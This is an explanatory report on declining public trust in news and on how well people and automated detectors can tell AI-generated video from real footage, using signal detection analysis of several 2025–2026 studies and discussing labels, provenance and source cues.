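# Public trust in news and the ability to judge video as AI-generated media spreads: labels, provenance badges and media literacy

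## Trust in news and what it means to judge a video correctly

Trust in news is people's willingness to rely on news organisations for accounts of events that they did not witness and mostly cannot check. Video has long been important to that trust. Fletcher, Andı and colleagues, in *The link between changing news use and trust* (2025), trace part of television's credibility to viewers' sense of seeing events at first hand. This is the "realism heuristic", media researchers' term for people's tendency to believe audiovisual material because it resembles the world. AI-generated media, meaning images, audio or video made wholly or largely by a generative AI model, undermines that habit. A short text prompt can now produce footage of a speech nobody gave or a flood that never happened. Such material, or real footage altered with AI, is usually called a deepfake when it presents as real a person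 or event that is not.

Trust in news reached its lowest recorded level in 2026, within a few years of convincing AI video becoming cheap to make. The evidence that AI video caused the decline is weaker than it looks, partly because "trust" can mean several different things.

### Trust in the news, in an outlet, in a clip

Scholars don't agree on a definition of trust in news, but Fletcher and colleagues find a common core. The audience expects to benefit from how news organisations do their job, and accepts some risk because it can't verify most reports itself. This trust is a subjective judgement and may not match how trustworthy the news is. A fall in trust could be the public's mistake or a sensible reaction to worse journalism.

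Surveys usually measure general trust by asking people whether they think they can trust most news most of the time, and reporting the share who agree. To measure trust in outlets, they ask about named brands one at a time. To measure belief in a particular item, they show respondents a specific claim, picture or clip and ask whether it is true. One person's answers to these questions can differ. Someone may distrust most news, trust the channel they have watched for twenty years, and still disbelieve one of its reports.

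The Reality Gap Index, a monthly YouGov survey of Americans, uses the item-level approach. It measures the percentage who believe at least one of the month's three leading false claims. In August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*, 35% of respondents believed that AI-generated photos and videos appearing to show Donald Trump were authentic, and another 38% were unsure. The index is limited because it counts only false claims, so a respondent who disbelieves everything gets a perfect score.

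### The 2026 figures

The best-known measure of general trust in news is the Digital News Report, an annual survey from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. For the fifteenth edition, published on 16 June 2026 (Reuters Institute, 2026), YouGov surveyed 97,520 adults online in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each, in late January and early February. It weighted the answers by age, gender and region, and by education and political leaning where it could.

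The sample reflects only people with internet access, and in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa only younger English speakers. YouGov did not draw respondents at random, so the survey has no conventional margin of error. The Institute advises great caution about differences of two points or less within a country.

Across all 48 markets, 37% of respondents said they trust most news most of the time, down from 40% in each of the two previous years and the lowest figure since the Reuters Institute began asking in 2015. The fall was modest but widespread, with trust dropping in 29 markets, and by five points or more in 19 of them. The largest falls listed in the Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026), the press release for the report, were ten points in the Philippines, nine in Ireland, and eight in Thailand, Peru and Poland. In the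 United States trust fell five points to 25%, and among right-leaning Americans it stood at 15%. Concern about misinformation increased.

Trust in individual outlets held up better than trust in news in general. The Institute describes trust in most brands in most markets as resilient, with exceptions such as CBS News and Fox News in the United States, which each lost ten points in a year, and CNN, which lost six. Richard Fletcher, the Institute's director of research and a co-author of the report, said in the Reuters Institute podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026) that where brands did lose trust, the declines were in most cases less steep than the decline for news in general.

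How can people go on trusting most of the outlets they know while trusting the news less?

### The composition effect

Part of the explanation may be that people now have different news in mind when they answer the general question about trust. For the first time, more people get news from social media and video networks than from television or from news organisations' own sites and apps. Globally, 30% call social media and video networks their main source, up from 22% five years earlier, and among people under 25 the figure is 52%. People tend to trust news on these platforms less than news in general. If they answer the general question by thinking of the mix of sources they use, average trust can fall even when trust in each source stays the same.

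Suppose a country has two sources, a television channel that 60% of people trust and a social feed that 20% trust.

| | Trust in the source (both years) | Share of news use, year 1 | Share of news use, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television channel | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Social feed | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Average trust, weighted by use | | 48% | 40% |

In the first year, average trust is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. In the second, it is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. The average falls by eight points even though nobody has changed their mind about either source. The drop equals the share of use that moved to the less trusted source (0.2) multiplied by the gap in trust between the two sources (40 points).

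Fletcher says this "might be" part of the reason overall trust fell more steeply than trust in brands, and the hedge is appropriate. Rough arithmetic suggests that the effect is too small to explain all of the 2026 fall. The share of people whose main source is social media or video rose by eight points in five years, or 1.6 points a year. Even if everyone trusted the old sources and nobody trusted the new ones, a shift at that pace would lower average trust by only 1.6 points a year, and the actual drop was three points. "Main source" is a crude measure of the mix of news a person sees, so this estimate is not conclusive.

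The channel itself may also affect trust. Fletcher and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to trust the same stories less when they reached them through Facebook. On a platform, a broadcaster's report appears among partisan posts, jokes and strangers ridiculing it, and people often can't recall afterwards which organisation it came from. This would mean that people trust the same journalism less, in addition to any effect of a change in the mix.

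### Why the fall is hard to pin on AI

Long-run evidence links declining trust to changes in how people get news. Fletcher and colleagues pooled 333 national surveys from 46 countries between 2015 and 2023, with 667,001 respondents. They found a small overall decline in trust, though trends differed between countries. Trust fell more where television news lost ground and social media news gained it. All of this happened before tools that turn a text prompt into realistic footage were in wide public use. Fletcher describes trust over the decade as falling quite steeply in many countries before the pandemic, rising briefly during it, and then holding steady for several years until it dropped in 2026.

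Even the link with social media is only a correlation, and the paper states that its analysis cannot identify the direction of causation. In comments reprinted by Media Confidential (2024), Fletcher thought the answer was probably "a bit of both", with new habits lowering trust and people who have lost trust looking elsewhere.

Many other factors may affect trust in news. It is correlated with trust in politics, and it tends to be lower in countries where people hear more criticism of the media. Audiences in 2026 were also unhappy with how journalists covered particular stories, above all migration, where the share who thought the news media were doing a bad job was 11 points higher than the share who thought they were doing a good one. As Fletcher acknowledged, an annual survey that asks different people each year whether they trust the news cannot separate these influences.

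None of this rules out an effect of AI on trust. Fletcher and colleagues cite research in which people who thought they were seeing more misinformation on social media came to trust the media less over time. AI fakes, and news stories about them, could plausibly add to that impression. Experiments on awareness of fakes test this idea more directly than trend data can. But the Digital News Report doesn't support the claim that trust is at a record low because of deepfakes.

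### Two ways to get a video wrong

A person watching a clip can err by believing a fake or by rejecting something real. The public worries mostly about the first mistake. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argues that bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake is a bigger worry than AI-made media duping people. Researchers call the advantage these bad actors gain the liar's dividend.

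With two kinds of video and two possible answers, there are four outcomes.

| | Viewer accepts it | Viewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Real video | Correct | Error: something real rejected |
| Fake video | Error: a fake believed | Correct |

Discernment is the gap between how often a person accepts true items and how often they accept false ones. Someone who accepts 80% of real videos and 50% of fakes has a discernment of 30 percentage points. General scepticism is lower belief in both true and false items, without any improvement in that gap. The two are easy to confuse when a study reports only how many people believed the fakes. For example, suppose three viewers each watch 100 real and 100 fake clips.

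| | Real clips accepted | Fake clips accepted | Discernment | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting viewer | 80 | 50 | 30 points | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Sceptical viewer | 50 | 20 | 30 points | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Discerning viewer | 80 | 20 | 60 points | 1.68 | 0 |

The sceptical viewer is no better than the trusting one at telling real videos from fake. They label 30 more real clips and 30 more fake clips "fake", so they fall for far fewer fakes but also reject more real videos. A campaign that turned trusting viewers into sceptical ones could still announce a 60% cut in deception.

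The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well people can tell two things apart from which answer they lean towards. Let H be the share of fakes that a viewer calls fake, and F the share of real clips that they wrongly call fake. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Then:

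- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias, c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is zero for a viewer who is guessing and rises as they get better at telling real videos from fake ones. Response bias is a tendency to favour one answer regardless of the video. In this formula, a positive c means a bias towards "real" and a negative c means a bias towards "fake", though some studies reverse the signs. Discernment, H − F, is a simpler measure of the same ability as d′. The two usually agree, but they can diverge when a viewer calls nearly every video real or nearly every video fake.

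Whether trust or scepticism does less damage depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the videos a person sees. Experiments often show equal numbers of real and fake clips. Suppose instead that a feed holds 1,000 clips and 50 are fake. The trusting viewer believes 25 fakes and rejects 190 real clips. The sceptical viewer believes 10 fakes and rejects 475 real clips, avoiding 15 fakes but wrongly rejecting 285 more real clips. Scepticism may still be preferable if believing a fake does enough harm, but that needs an argument.

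Americans seem to lean towards scepticism. Government Technology's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* reports a YouGov survey in which people who were unsure about online content were six times more likely to assume it was fake than real. More than 60% said they came across such content at least several times a week. The tendency to assume "fake" looks like response bias, but the survey doesn't show whether the assumption was wrong. If most of the doubtful content in someone's feed is fake, guessing "fake" is reasonable.

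### What people say about being fooled

Polls that ask people about their own experience can't replace the four-outcome table. Rafferty (2026), in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, reported a Scripps News/Talker Research poll published in October 2026, before the American midterm elections. The 43% figure is hard to interpret. A voter whom an ad has fooled completely still believes it and will answer no. Another may have mistaken a genuine ad for an AI-made one and will answer yes. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 43%.

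Answers about confidence are even harder to interpret, because they depend so much on how the question is worded. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* reports that 71% of 1,000 adults surveyed in November 2025 had at least some confidence, including 26% who chose "somewhat confident". When YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked 1,082 American adults in April how often they could tell a video of a real person from one created by AI, 10% answered "always" and 25% "usually". In Britain, just 3% of people think it very easy to tell whether an online video is genuine, according to a YouGov poll for the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reported in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). These three polls could be used to portray the public as either overconfident or helpless, but none of them measured whether people judged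 videos correctly.

### Made with AI is not the same as false

So far this report has used "fake" both for videos made by AI and for videos that mislead people. These meanings need separating, because a video's origin does not determine what it leads people to believe. A genuine clip of a flood from ten years ago contains no AI, but it deceives anyone who believes a caption presenting it as this morning's news. An AI-made animation of a bridge that a city plans to build deceives nobody if it is presented as an artist's impression.

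The clip with the false caption belongs to the larger family. According to Gulf Today, Full Fact's 2026 annual report warns that people mislead with genuine information more often than they fabricate it outright. In October Full Fact's *What’s the harm?* (2026) put AI-generated false content at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That is a great deal for a technology this young, and it still leaves more than three quarters of the work elsewhere. (Fact-checkers choose what to check, so this is a share of their caseload and not of what the public sees.)

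The stakes also vary among AI-made falsehoods. For *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster examined 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 94 created a substantively false or misleading understanding, while 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. They also judged that 46 of the 112 could plausibly contribute to specific consequences such as unrest, fraud or harm to health, while the other 66 had little or no such potential. The sample was a snapshot and included only misinformation, so it cannot show how much AI-made video is harmless.

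If a study asks viewers whether something was made with AI, a good score doesn't show that they can tell what is true. A viewer who rejects every AI-made image as false will sometimes reject accurate information.

An AI label is a notice on a post saying that AI made or altered its content. A provenance badge is a visible mark that opens a signed record of where a media file came from and how it was edited. The open technical standard for these records is C2PA, and users see them under the name Content Credentials. Media literacy is the knowledge and habits people use to find, evaluate and interpret media. If someone reposts an old flood clip with a new caption that presents it as recent, an AI label doesn't help, because AI did not make or alter the clip. A badge might help if the file still carries its record and the viewer opens it and notices the date. A viewer in the habit of searching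 for other reports of the flood has a fair chance of catching the deception without a label or badge.

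## Whether people can tell AI-made video by looking

A viewer who doubts a clip can look closely for signs of AI, such as lips that don't match the words or a reflection in the wrong place. In 2026 several research groups tested how well this works on footage from current video generators, which are AI models that make clips from a written prompt (text-to-video) or a still picture (image-to-video). On average viewers did somewhat better than chance, but with the most convincing generator they did no better than guessing. The researchers asked only whether AI had made a clip, not whether the clip would mislead anyone.

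### The 2026 tests

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) concentrated on the kind of footage a political forger might want, in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They collected 271 real clips, had an AI model describe each one in words, and gave the descriptions to seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6. They also used the three open-source generators to make versions that start from the real clip's first frame. Every clip lasts five seconds and has no sound.

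About 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, judged clips in 232 sessions. Each session contained 30 clips, half of them fake, and the researchers didn't tell participants the proportion. The clips came from DF26 and two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, whose fakes mostly swap or animate a face. Participants caught 74.5% of the fakes from CelebDF++ and 69.8% of those from DeepSpeak v2, but only 52.6% of those from DF26. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three collections (75.5%, 72.8% and 76.0%).

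Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. They made fakes by having nine generators continue the first frames of 1,830 real clips. Twenty reviewers then judged the fakes and the originals as real, generated or uncertain. They answered "generated" for 60.3% of the fakes they judged and 22.8% of the real clips. The reviewers were unusually practised, since the design implies nearly 2,700 judgements each. About nine in ten of the clips were fake.

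Two studies from November 2026 used more ordinary viewers. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, along with real footage of the same topics. The viewers were right 62.5% of the time. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, gave 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists a harder task. They put the clips through simulated reposting on social media, cropped some and changed the speed of others, partly to remove cues that viewers could exploit. Viewers correctly identified 44.5% of the fake clips and 66.9% of the real ones. The specialists did no better than the undergraduates, though 13 people are too few to settle whether expertise helps.

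A smaller test by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60% accuracy among 87 viewers. The largest sample comes from Runway, a company with a stake in the result. For its study *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, 1,043 people each judged ten real clips and ten that Runway's Gen-4.5 model had made from the first frames of stock footage. Runway generated each clip once and used whatever came out, which reasonably guards against picking the most convincing results. Overall accuracy was 57.1%.

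| Test | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 60.3% | 22.8% | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Shykula and colleagues (DF26) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Xue and colleagues | 61.5% | 36.6% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Runway | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Liu and colleagues | 44.5% | 33.1% | 0.30 | 0.29 |

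Xue and colleagues published their own values of d′ and c; the other values follow from the percentages. All six groups showed some ability to tell real from fake, but not much. By comparison, the discerning viewer in the previous section's example had a d′ of 1.68. The order of the rows probably depends as much on the choice of clips as on the viewers, so it isn't reliable evidence of a trend.

Before any of the seven DF26 generators existed, Diel and colleagues had found human accuracy to be near chance in a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies, which Shykula and colleagues cite.

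### Why 52.6% does not mean guessing

Participants in the study by Shykula and colleagues caught 52.6% of the fake clips and called 24% of the real ones fake. They caught more than twice as many fakes as they would have by guessing "fake" at random 24% of the time. The paper describes 52.6% as barely above chance, which would be right if participants had called half of all the clips fake.

With H = 0.526 and F = 0.24, the formulas from the previous section give:

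- d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.24) = 0.065 − (−0.706) ≈ 0.77
- c = −½ × [0.065 + (−0.706)] ≈ 0.32

The d′ is well above zero, and the average of the two accuracy rates also rules out guessing. That average is (52.6 + 76.0) ÷ 2 = 64.3%, whereas a guesser would average 50% however often they answered "fake". The participants had a modest ability to see the difference but were reluctant to say "fake".

The positive c for DF26 reflects more realistic fakes rather than more trusting viewers. The same calculation gives a d′ of 1.35 for CelebDF++ and 1.13 for DeepSpeak v2, with c close to zero for both. Participants saw clips from all three collections in random order, without knowing which was which, and called real clips fake at nearly the same rate in each. Response bias, c, measures how much suspicion a viewer needs before saying "fake", relative to the midpoint between the typical real clip and the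 typical fake. When fakes look more like real footage, that midpoint moves towards the real clips, so a viewer whose threshold hasn't changed appears to lean towards "real".

### How often a "fake" verdict is right

Suppose a viewer with the DF26 error rates calls a clip fake. The chance that the verdict is right depends on the base rate, b, through Bayes' rule:

P(fake, given a "fake" verdict) = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

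If viewers judge 52.6% of fake clips and 24% of real clips to be fake, the share of those judgments that are right depends on how many clips are fake. When 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, viewers will judge about 26 of them and 228 real clips to be fake, so they will be right about 10% of the time. When 500 are fake, the counts are 263 fake clips and 120 real ones, so they will be right about 69% of the time.

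| | 5% of clips are fake | 50% of clips are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 26 | 263 |
| Real clips called fake | 228 | 120 |
| "Fake" verdicts that are right | 10% | 69% |
| "Real" verdicts that are right | 97% | 62% |

In the first feed, nine out of ten videos judged to be AI-made are genuine. The 97% in the bottom row is only two points above the 95% a person would get by believing every video.

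The calculation assumes that people keep the same error rates when fakes become rarer. But someone who seldom sees a fake may say "fake" less often, which would reduce false accusations and let more fakes through. In the example, a viewer's suspicion doubles the probability that the clip is fake, from 5% to 10%, which makes it reasonable to check further but not to dismiss the clip.

### What viewers look for

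In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) studied how 195 people judged deepfake videos. Their questionnaire includes a reasonable list of the visual cues people use: uneven skin and badly rendered eyes, lips out of step with speech, stiff gestures, misshapen objects, unnatural reflections, faulty logos or subtitles, inconsistent lighting, and glitches.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips, half real and half generated by Veo 3.1. When asked afterwards how they had spotted AI, 25 described looking for things that broke the laws of physics or were inconsistent. The other 15 relied on a general feeling, with comments such as "Everything looks too perfect". Average accuracy was 66.4%.

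The flaws in these clips were often small and away from the action. In one, a burning stick pops a balloon while one stick on the apparatus beside it becomes two. Participants asked only to describe the video mostly watched the balloon, while those asked to detect AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus. In another clip, a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown as an orange ball rolls past, and people who thought the clip was real had spent more time looking elsewhere.

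People seem to judge AI-made video more accurately after a second viewing. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played every clip twice before asking 40 people to judge it. On the first viewing, people tended to follow the movement, such as the stream of juice in a clip of a drink dispenser. On the second, their gaze was harder to predict, and in the juice clip they looked more at the liquid level, which stayed the same while the dispenser poured. Accuracy was 78.4%, compared with 70.8% for clips of the same kind in the single-viewing experiment. The participants and some of the scenes differed between the two experiments, so this comparison is only suggestive.

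In the single-viewing eye-tracking experiment, people looked at real and AI-made clips in almost the same way, but their gaze varied with whether they believed a clip was real. Viewers who mistook an AI-made clip for a real one rested their eyes on more points than those who caught it, perhaps because they had searched for a flaw and given up. In the two-viewing experiment, however, people did look at AI-made clips differently, returning to the same few places. Whatever explains the difference, viewers in both experiments could not tell at a glance that a clip was artificial and had to look in the right place.

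Visible flaws are a fragile basis for a defence because developers want to remove them. Shi and colleagues present eye-tracking as a way of evaluating and improving generators, so research on what gives AI video away also helps developers fix it. In *Detecting AI-Generated Video*, a survey of detection methods, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that looking for visual artefacts is becoming insufficient as videos grow more realistic. Advice to check the hands or the lip movements therefore goes out of date quickly, and a viewer who follows it and finds nothing wrong may also take that as evidence that the clip is real.

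### Generators, scenes and sound

Detection rates in DF26 varied widely around the average, depending on which model made the video. Participants caught 76.5% of clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75.2% from Wan 2.6, but only 47.5% from Veo 3.1. When the video started from a real first frame, they caught 33.6% of clips from the older Wan 2.2 and 25.2% from LTX 2.3. They called real clips fake about as often as the LTX clips, 24.0% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.04 on a scale where 0 means people cannot tell the two apart. Each detection rate rests on roughly 100 to 130 answers and could be off by seven to ten points, which is too little to account for the gap of about 50 points between the highest and lowest rates.

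How good a clip looks and how easily it passes for real footage of a particular kind seem to be separate. Grok Imagine had the highest score of the seven generators on a public leaderboard of video quality, yet people spotted its clips most often. Commercial generators are also not consistently harder to spot than open-source ones. Liang and colleagues found that reviewers identified 68.6% of clips from open-source generators as AI-made but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones, with the lowest rates for Seedance 2.0 (40.7%) and Kling (45.1%). In DF26, people spotted clips from commercial generators more often than clips from open-source ones.

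The method of generation also matters, although the evidence is unclear. Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers recognised 79% of image-to-video clips as AI-made and 43% of text-to-video clips. But they used a different tool for each technique, so the gap may reflect the tools. In DF26, videos from two of the three open-source generators were harder to detect when they started from a real frame, while videos from the third were slightly easier to detect.

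Viewers were better at spotting Gen-4.5 video when it showed people. Runway reports accuracy of 58–65% for faces, hands and human actions, and 45–47% for animals and architecture, which is below chance. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers recognised real environmental footage as real only about 48% of the time. The researchers infer a general bias towards assuming AI, but their averages don't support that, since viewers called 57% of the fakes and 36% of the real clips AI-generated, or slightly less than half of all clips. Viewers were overly suspicious only of landscapes, perhaps because so much real nature footage looks too beautiful to be real.

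Most of these tests used silent video. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2025) showed people the same 30 clips with and without sound. Accuracy was 50.7% without sound and 55.9% with it, so silent tests may underestimate viewers' accuracy by a few points. Sound can reveal more flaws in a fake, such as a voice that doesn't match the lips. Understanding the language also helped a little.

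Results also depend heavily on the task viewers are given. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably identified AI-made clips when they compared them with real ones in pairs. This is easier than judging clips one at a time, as people must do in a feed, where the real version doesn't appear alongside the fake. Under the standard signal detection model, a viewer with a d′ (sensitivity) of 0.77 would choose correctly from a pair about 71% of the time but would judge single clips correctly at most 65% of the time.

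### Individual skill and confidence

Runway's headline finding was that less than 10% of people could tell the difference between real and AI-made clips. Participants passed if they judged at least 15 of 20 clips correctly, and 99 people (9.5%) did. This threshold is strict for a short test, so people who failed may still have some ability. Passing is also weak evidence of skill, because if all 1,043 participants had the same 57.1% chance of judging each clip correctly, about 8% would still have reached 15 by luck. The result is close to what one would expect if nearly everyone were only slightly better than chance.

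Some people are probably better than others at recognizing AI-made video. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the top quarter of participants averaged 82% and the bottom quarter 45%. But the test had only 18 clips, so luck had a large effect on scores. If everyone had the same underlying accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figure was 14. Much of the gap between the top and bottom quarters would therefore disappear on a second test.

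Skill in one medium may not carry over to another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found no evidence that people who were good at spotting artificial faces were also good at spotting artificial voices. In the survey by Cooke and colleagues, older participants did worse, and people who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media did no better than people who had never come across it. (Deliberate training can produce gains, which is a different matter from familiarity.)

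The opinion polls in the previous section measured confidence but not accuracy. Xue and colleagues measured both. As a group, their participants predicted their own accuracy well, expecting before they started to get 61.9% of clips right and actually getting 62.5%. But they overestimated how they compared with others, placing themselves on average at the 63rd percentile when the true average has to be the 50th.

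The good group average hides people who overestimated or underestimated themselves. The bottom quarter expected to score 59% and scored 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and scored 82%. Some of this comes from sorting people by a noisy score, since the bottom quarter includes people who were unlucky. Still, expectations barely differed between the best and worst performers, so a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether to believe them. Older participants scored lower but didn't expect to. Participants who rated their own AI literacy highly scored better, but they overestimated themselves by more.

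Participants who were more certain than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share clips they believed to be real, and less willing to share clips they believed to be AI-made. This is a correlation, and participants gave their verdict, certainty and willingness to share one after another, so their earlier answers may have influenced later ones. Chen and Goh found that their participants were more overconfident about deepfakes than about real videos, which makes overconfidence more worrying.

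### From the laboratory to the feed

Experiments ask participants whether a clip is real, but people scrolling through a feed don't see that question. The question changes how people watch, as the balloon clip showed, and can also make them doubt real video. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some viewers of an unaltered video said yes when the researchers asked whether it had been digitally altered. Laboratory conditions also make judging video easier than it is in daily life. In the DF26 study, participants could replay each clip up to ten times and had nothing else to attend to.

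The survey by Cooke and colleagues imitated a news feed in its layout and mix of material. Its 1,276 participants did worse than those in most of the tests above. Across images, audio and video, they correctly identified 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of items with synthetic content, a d′ of only about 0.09. The researchers suspect that the feed-like conditions lowered the scores. That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it because their material also differed from that used in the other tests. Despite the feed-like design, participants also knew that their task was to classify the items.

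People who see a video in a real feed also have evidence beyond how it looks, because they can see who posted it or search for other reports of the same event. In their study, Cooke and colleagues deliberately left out captions, comments and share counts, and gave participants no way to look up a source.

Because of these differences, laboratory scores probably overestimate what people notice when they aren't looking for fakes, and underestimate what a suspicious person can establish with a few minutes and a search engine. The scores are still good enough evidence that looking at a clip, even carefully, doesn't give a viewer grounds for a firm verdict.

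### Automatic detectors on the same clips

Software can measure patterns too faint for people to see, and it is sometimes better at spotting AI-made video. On the LTX 2.3 clips that people couldn't tell from real footage, three detectors had AUC scores between 79.5% and 83.8%. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%.

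The nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested scored between 44.0% and 69.7% on DF26 as a whole, compared with 75.6–94.3% on CelebDF++. The viewers' d′ of 0.77 converts to about 71% on the same scale, roughly equal to the best detector's score. This agrees with earlier work described in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, in which software did far better than people on still images but people may have had a slight advantage on video.

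The detectors failed partly because all nine were trained on old data, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. When the researchers retrained the best one on clips from a single modern generator, its score rose above 93% for Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, none of which were in its training data. Its score stayed at about 70% for Kling 3.0, and retraining on a different generator's clips lowered its average score.

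Automated detectors also tend to fail on the fakes that people find hardest to spot. Liang and colleagues selected 633 fake crisis clips that all five reviewers had judged real. Seven conventional detectors averaged an AUC of 47.5% on these clips, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 55% accurate when the fakes were combined with an equal number of real clips.

Reposting makes fakes even harder to detect, because each upload compresses the file and erases faint traces of generation. Liu and colleagues found that WaveRep, a detector that relies on such traces, fell from an AUC of 0.93 to nearly 0.5 within five rounds of simulated reposting. When they limited each of 18 detectors to wrongly flagging 1% of real clips, the best, again WaveRep, caught 14% of fakes. In a feed where 5% of clips are fake, about 43% of the clips it flagged would be fake, compared with 10% of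 those flagged by the DF26 viewers, but it would miss 86% of the fakes.

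## How viewers use the source and context of a video

A viewer who can't tell by looking whether a clip is real still has other evidence. In a feed, a video of an explosion comes with an account name, a like count, comments and perhaps a broadcaster's logo. It also fits or clashes with what the viewer already believes. Some of this evidence is much more reliable than a close look at the footage, but a forger can imitate nearly all of it.

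Psychologists distinguish heuristic judgement, in which a person relies on one or two quick cues ("I know this channel"), from deliberate judgement, in which they gather more evidence and weigh it more carefully. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) note in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* that people with a lot to look at and little time regularly rely on heuristics. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because trusting a careful broadcaster is quick and will usually work better than studying a speaker's lips.

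### The account and the outlet

In mid-2023, Vaccari and colleagues tested how much a source matters by showing 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a text message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it carried either a BBC News logo and link or no source. People who saw the logo rated the message 0.25 points more believable on a scale from 0 to 4, and were less inclined to ask the sender for more information. Their responses to false messages with the logo did not differ significantly from responses to true messages.

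The logo had a small effect, explaining 1% or less of the variation in any response. Whether the message was true mattered even less, perhaps because the falsehoods were hard to spot. The false climate message predicted that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true one predicted 0.1–0.2°C, and a reader who doesn't know the figure has little except the logo to judge by.

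Evidence on video is more limited but points the same way. In *Assessing the perceived credibility of deepfakes*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 518 people and found that deepfakes seemed more credible when the account posting them had more followers. Discrediting a speaker, however, may have less effect than expected. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, an experiment with 1,250 British adults, a voiceover introduced the witness in a deepfake either as a respected local doctor or in terms meant to make the witness less credible. The discrediting introduction did not make a warning about the deepfake more effective.

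Experiments with headlines often find that showing the source makes little difference. In a 2020 study by Dias and colleagues, which Vaccari and colleagues discuss, making the outlet's name more prominent did not change how plausible people found headlines. Headlines from more trusted outlets were already more plausible, so the name added little. The name did matter when a headline's plausibility didn't match people's trust in the outlet, for instance when a reputable outlet published something misleading. A forger who puts a trusted logo on a false story deliberately creates the same mismatch.

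### News creators

People still largely trust the news providers they know best, according to the University of Oxford (2026), and for many, those providers now include individuals. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) reports that 27% of people get news each week from creators, meaning individuals or groups who publish mainly through social and video networks and have some impact on public debate.

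The public tends to see creators as less trustworthy than traditional media. But in the United States, the 12% of respondents who get all or most of their news from creators are three times as likely as the general public to call creators more trustworthy than mainstream media. These respondents may trust creators because they are familiar with them, or they may have turned to creators because they already distrusted mainstream media.

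In December 2025 Nick Shirley, a right-wing YouTuber with almost two million followers, made a video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. It drew more than 100 million views, Vice President J. D. Vance amplified it, and federal investigations followed, although the Reuters Institute describes the evidence as limited. Viewers could not have determined whether the allegation was true just by confirming that the footage was genuine and that Shirley had posted it.

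### Likes and comments

Approval from other viewers also makes a fake more convincing. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, popularity made a deepfake more credible, as did the follower count. But a like shows only that somebody enjoyed or agreed with a video, and people can buy likes in bulk.

Comments can include reasons for judging a video real or AI-generated, though these are often about how the clip looks. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) describes commenters discussing splashes, shadows and collisions in videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. One thought a reflection on the floor was "too real to be AI".

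Groups can still be fairly good at identifying AI-made media. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and videos are AI-made. On 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer, the group's overall opinion was right 72% of the time. The group caught 95 of 119 AI-made items but also called 55 of 166 real ones AI-made. This gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a c of about −0.20, which indicates a lean towards "fake". Viewers in the laboratory tests leaned slightly towards "real" or not at all. Most of the items were photos, but accuracy on the 44 videos was similar, at 75%.

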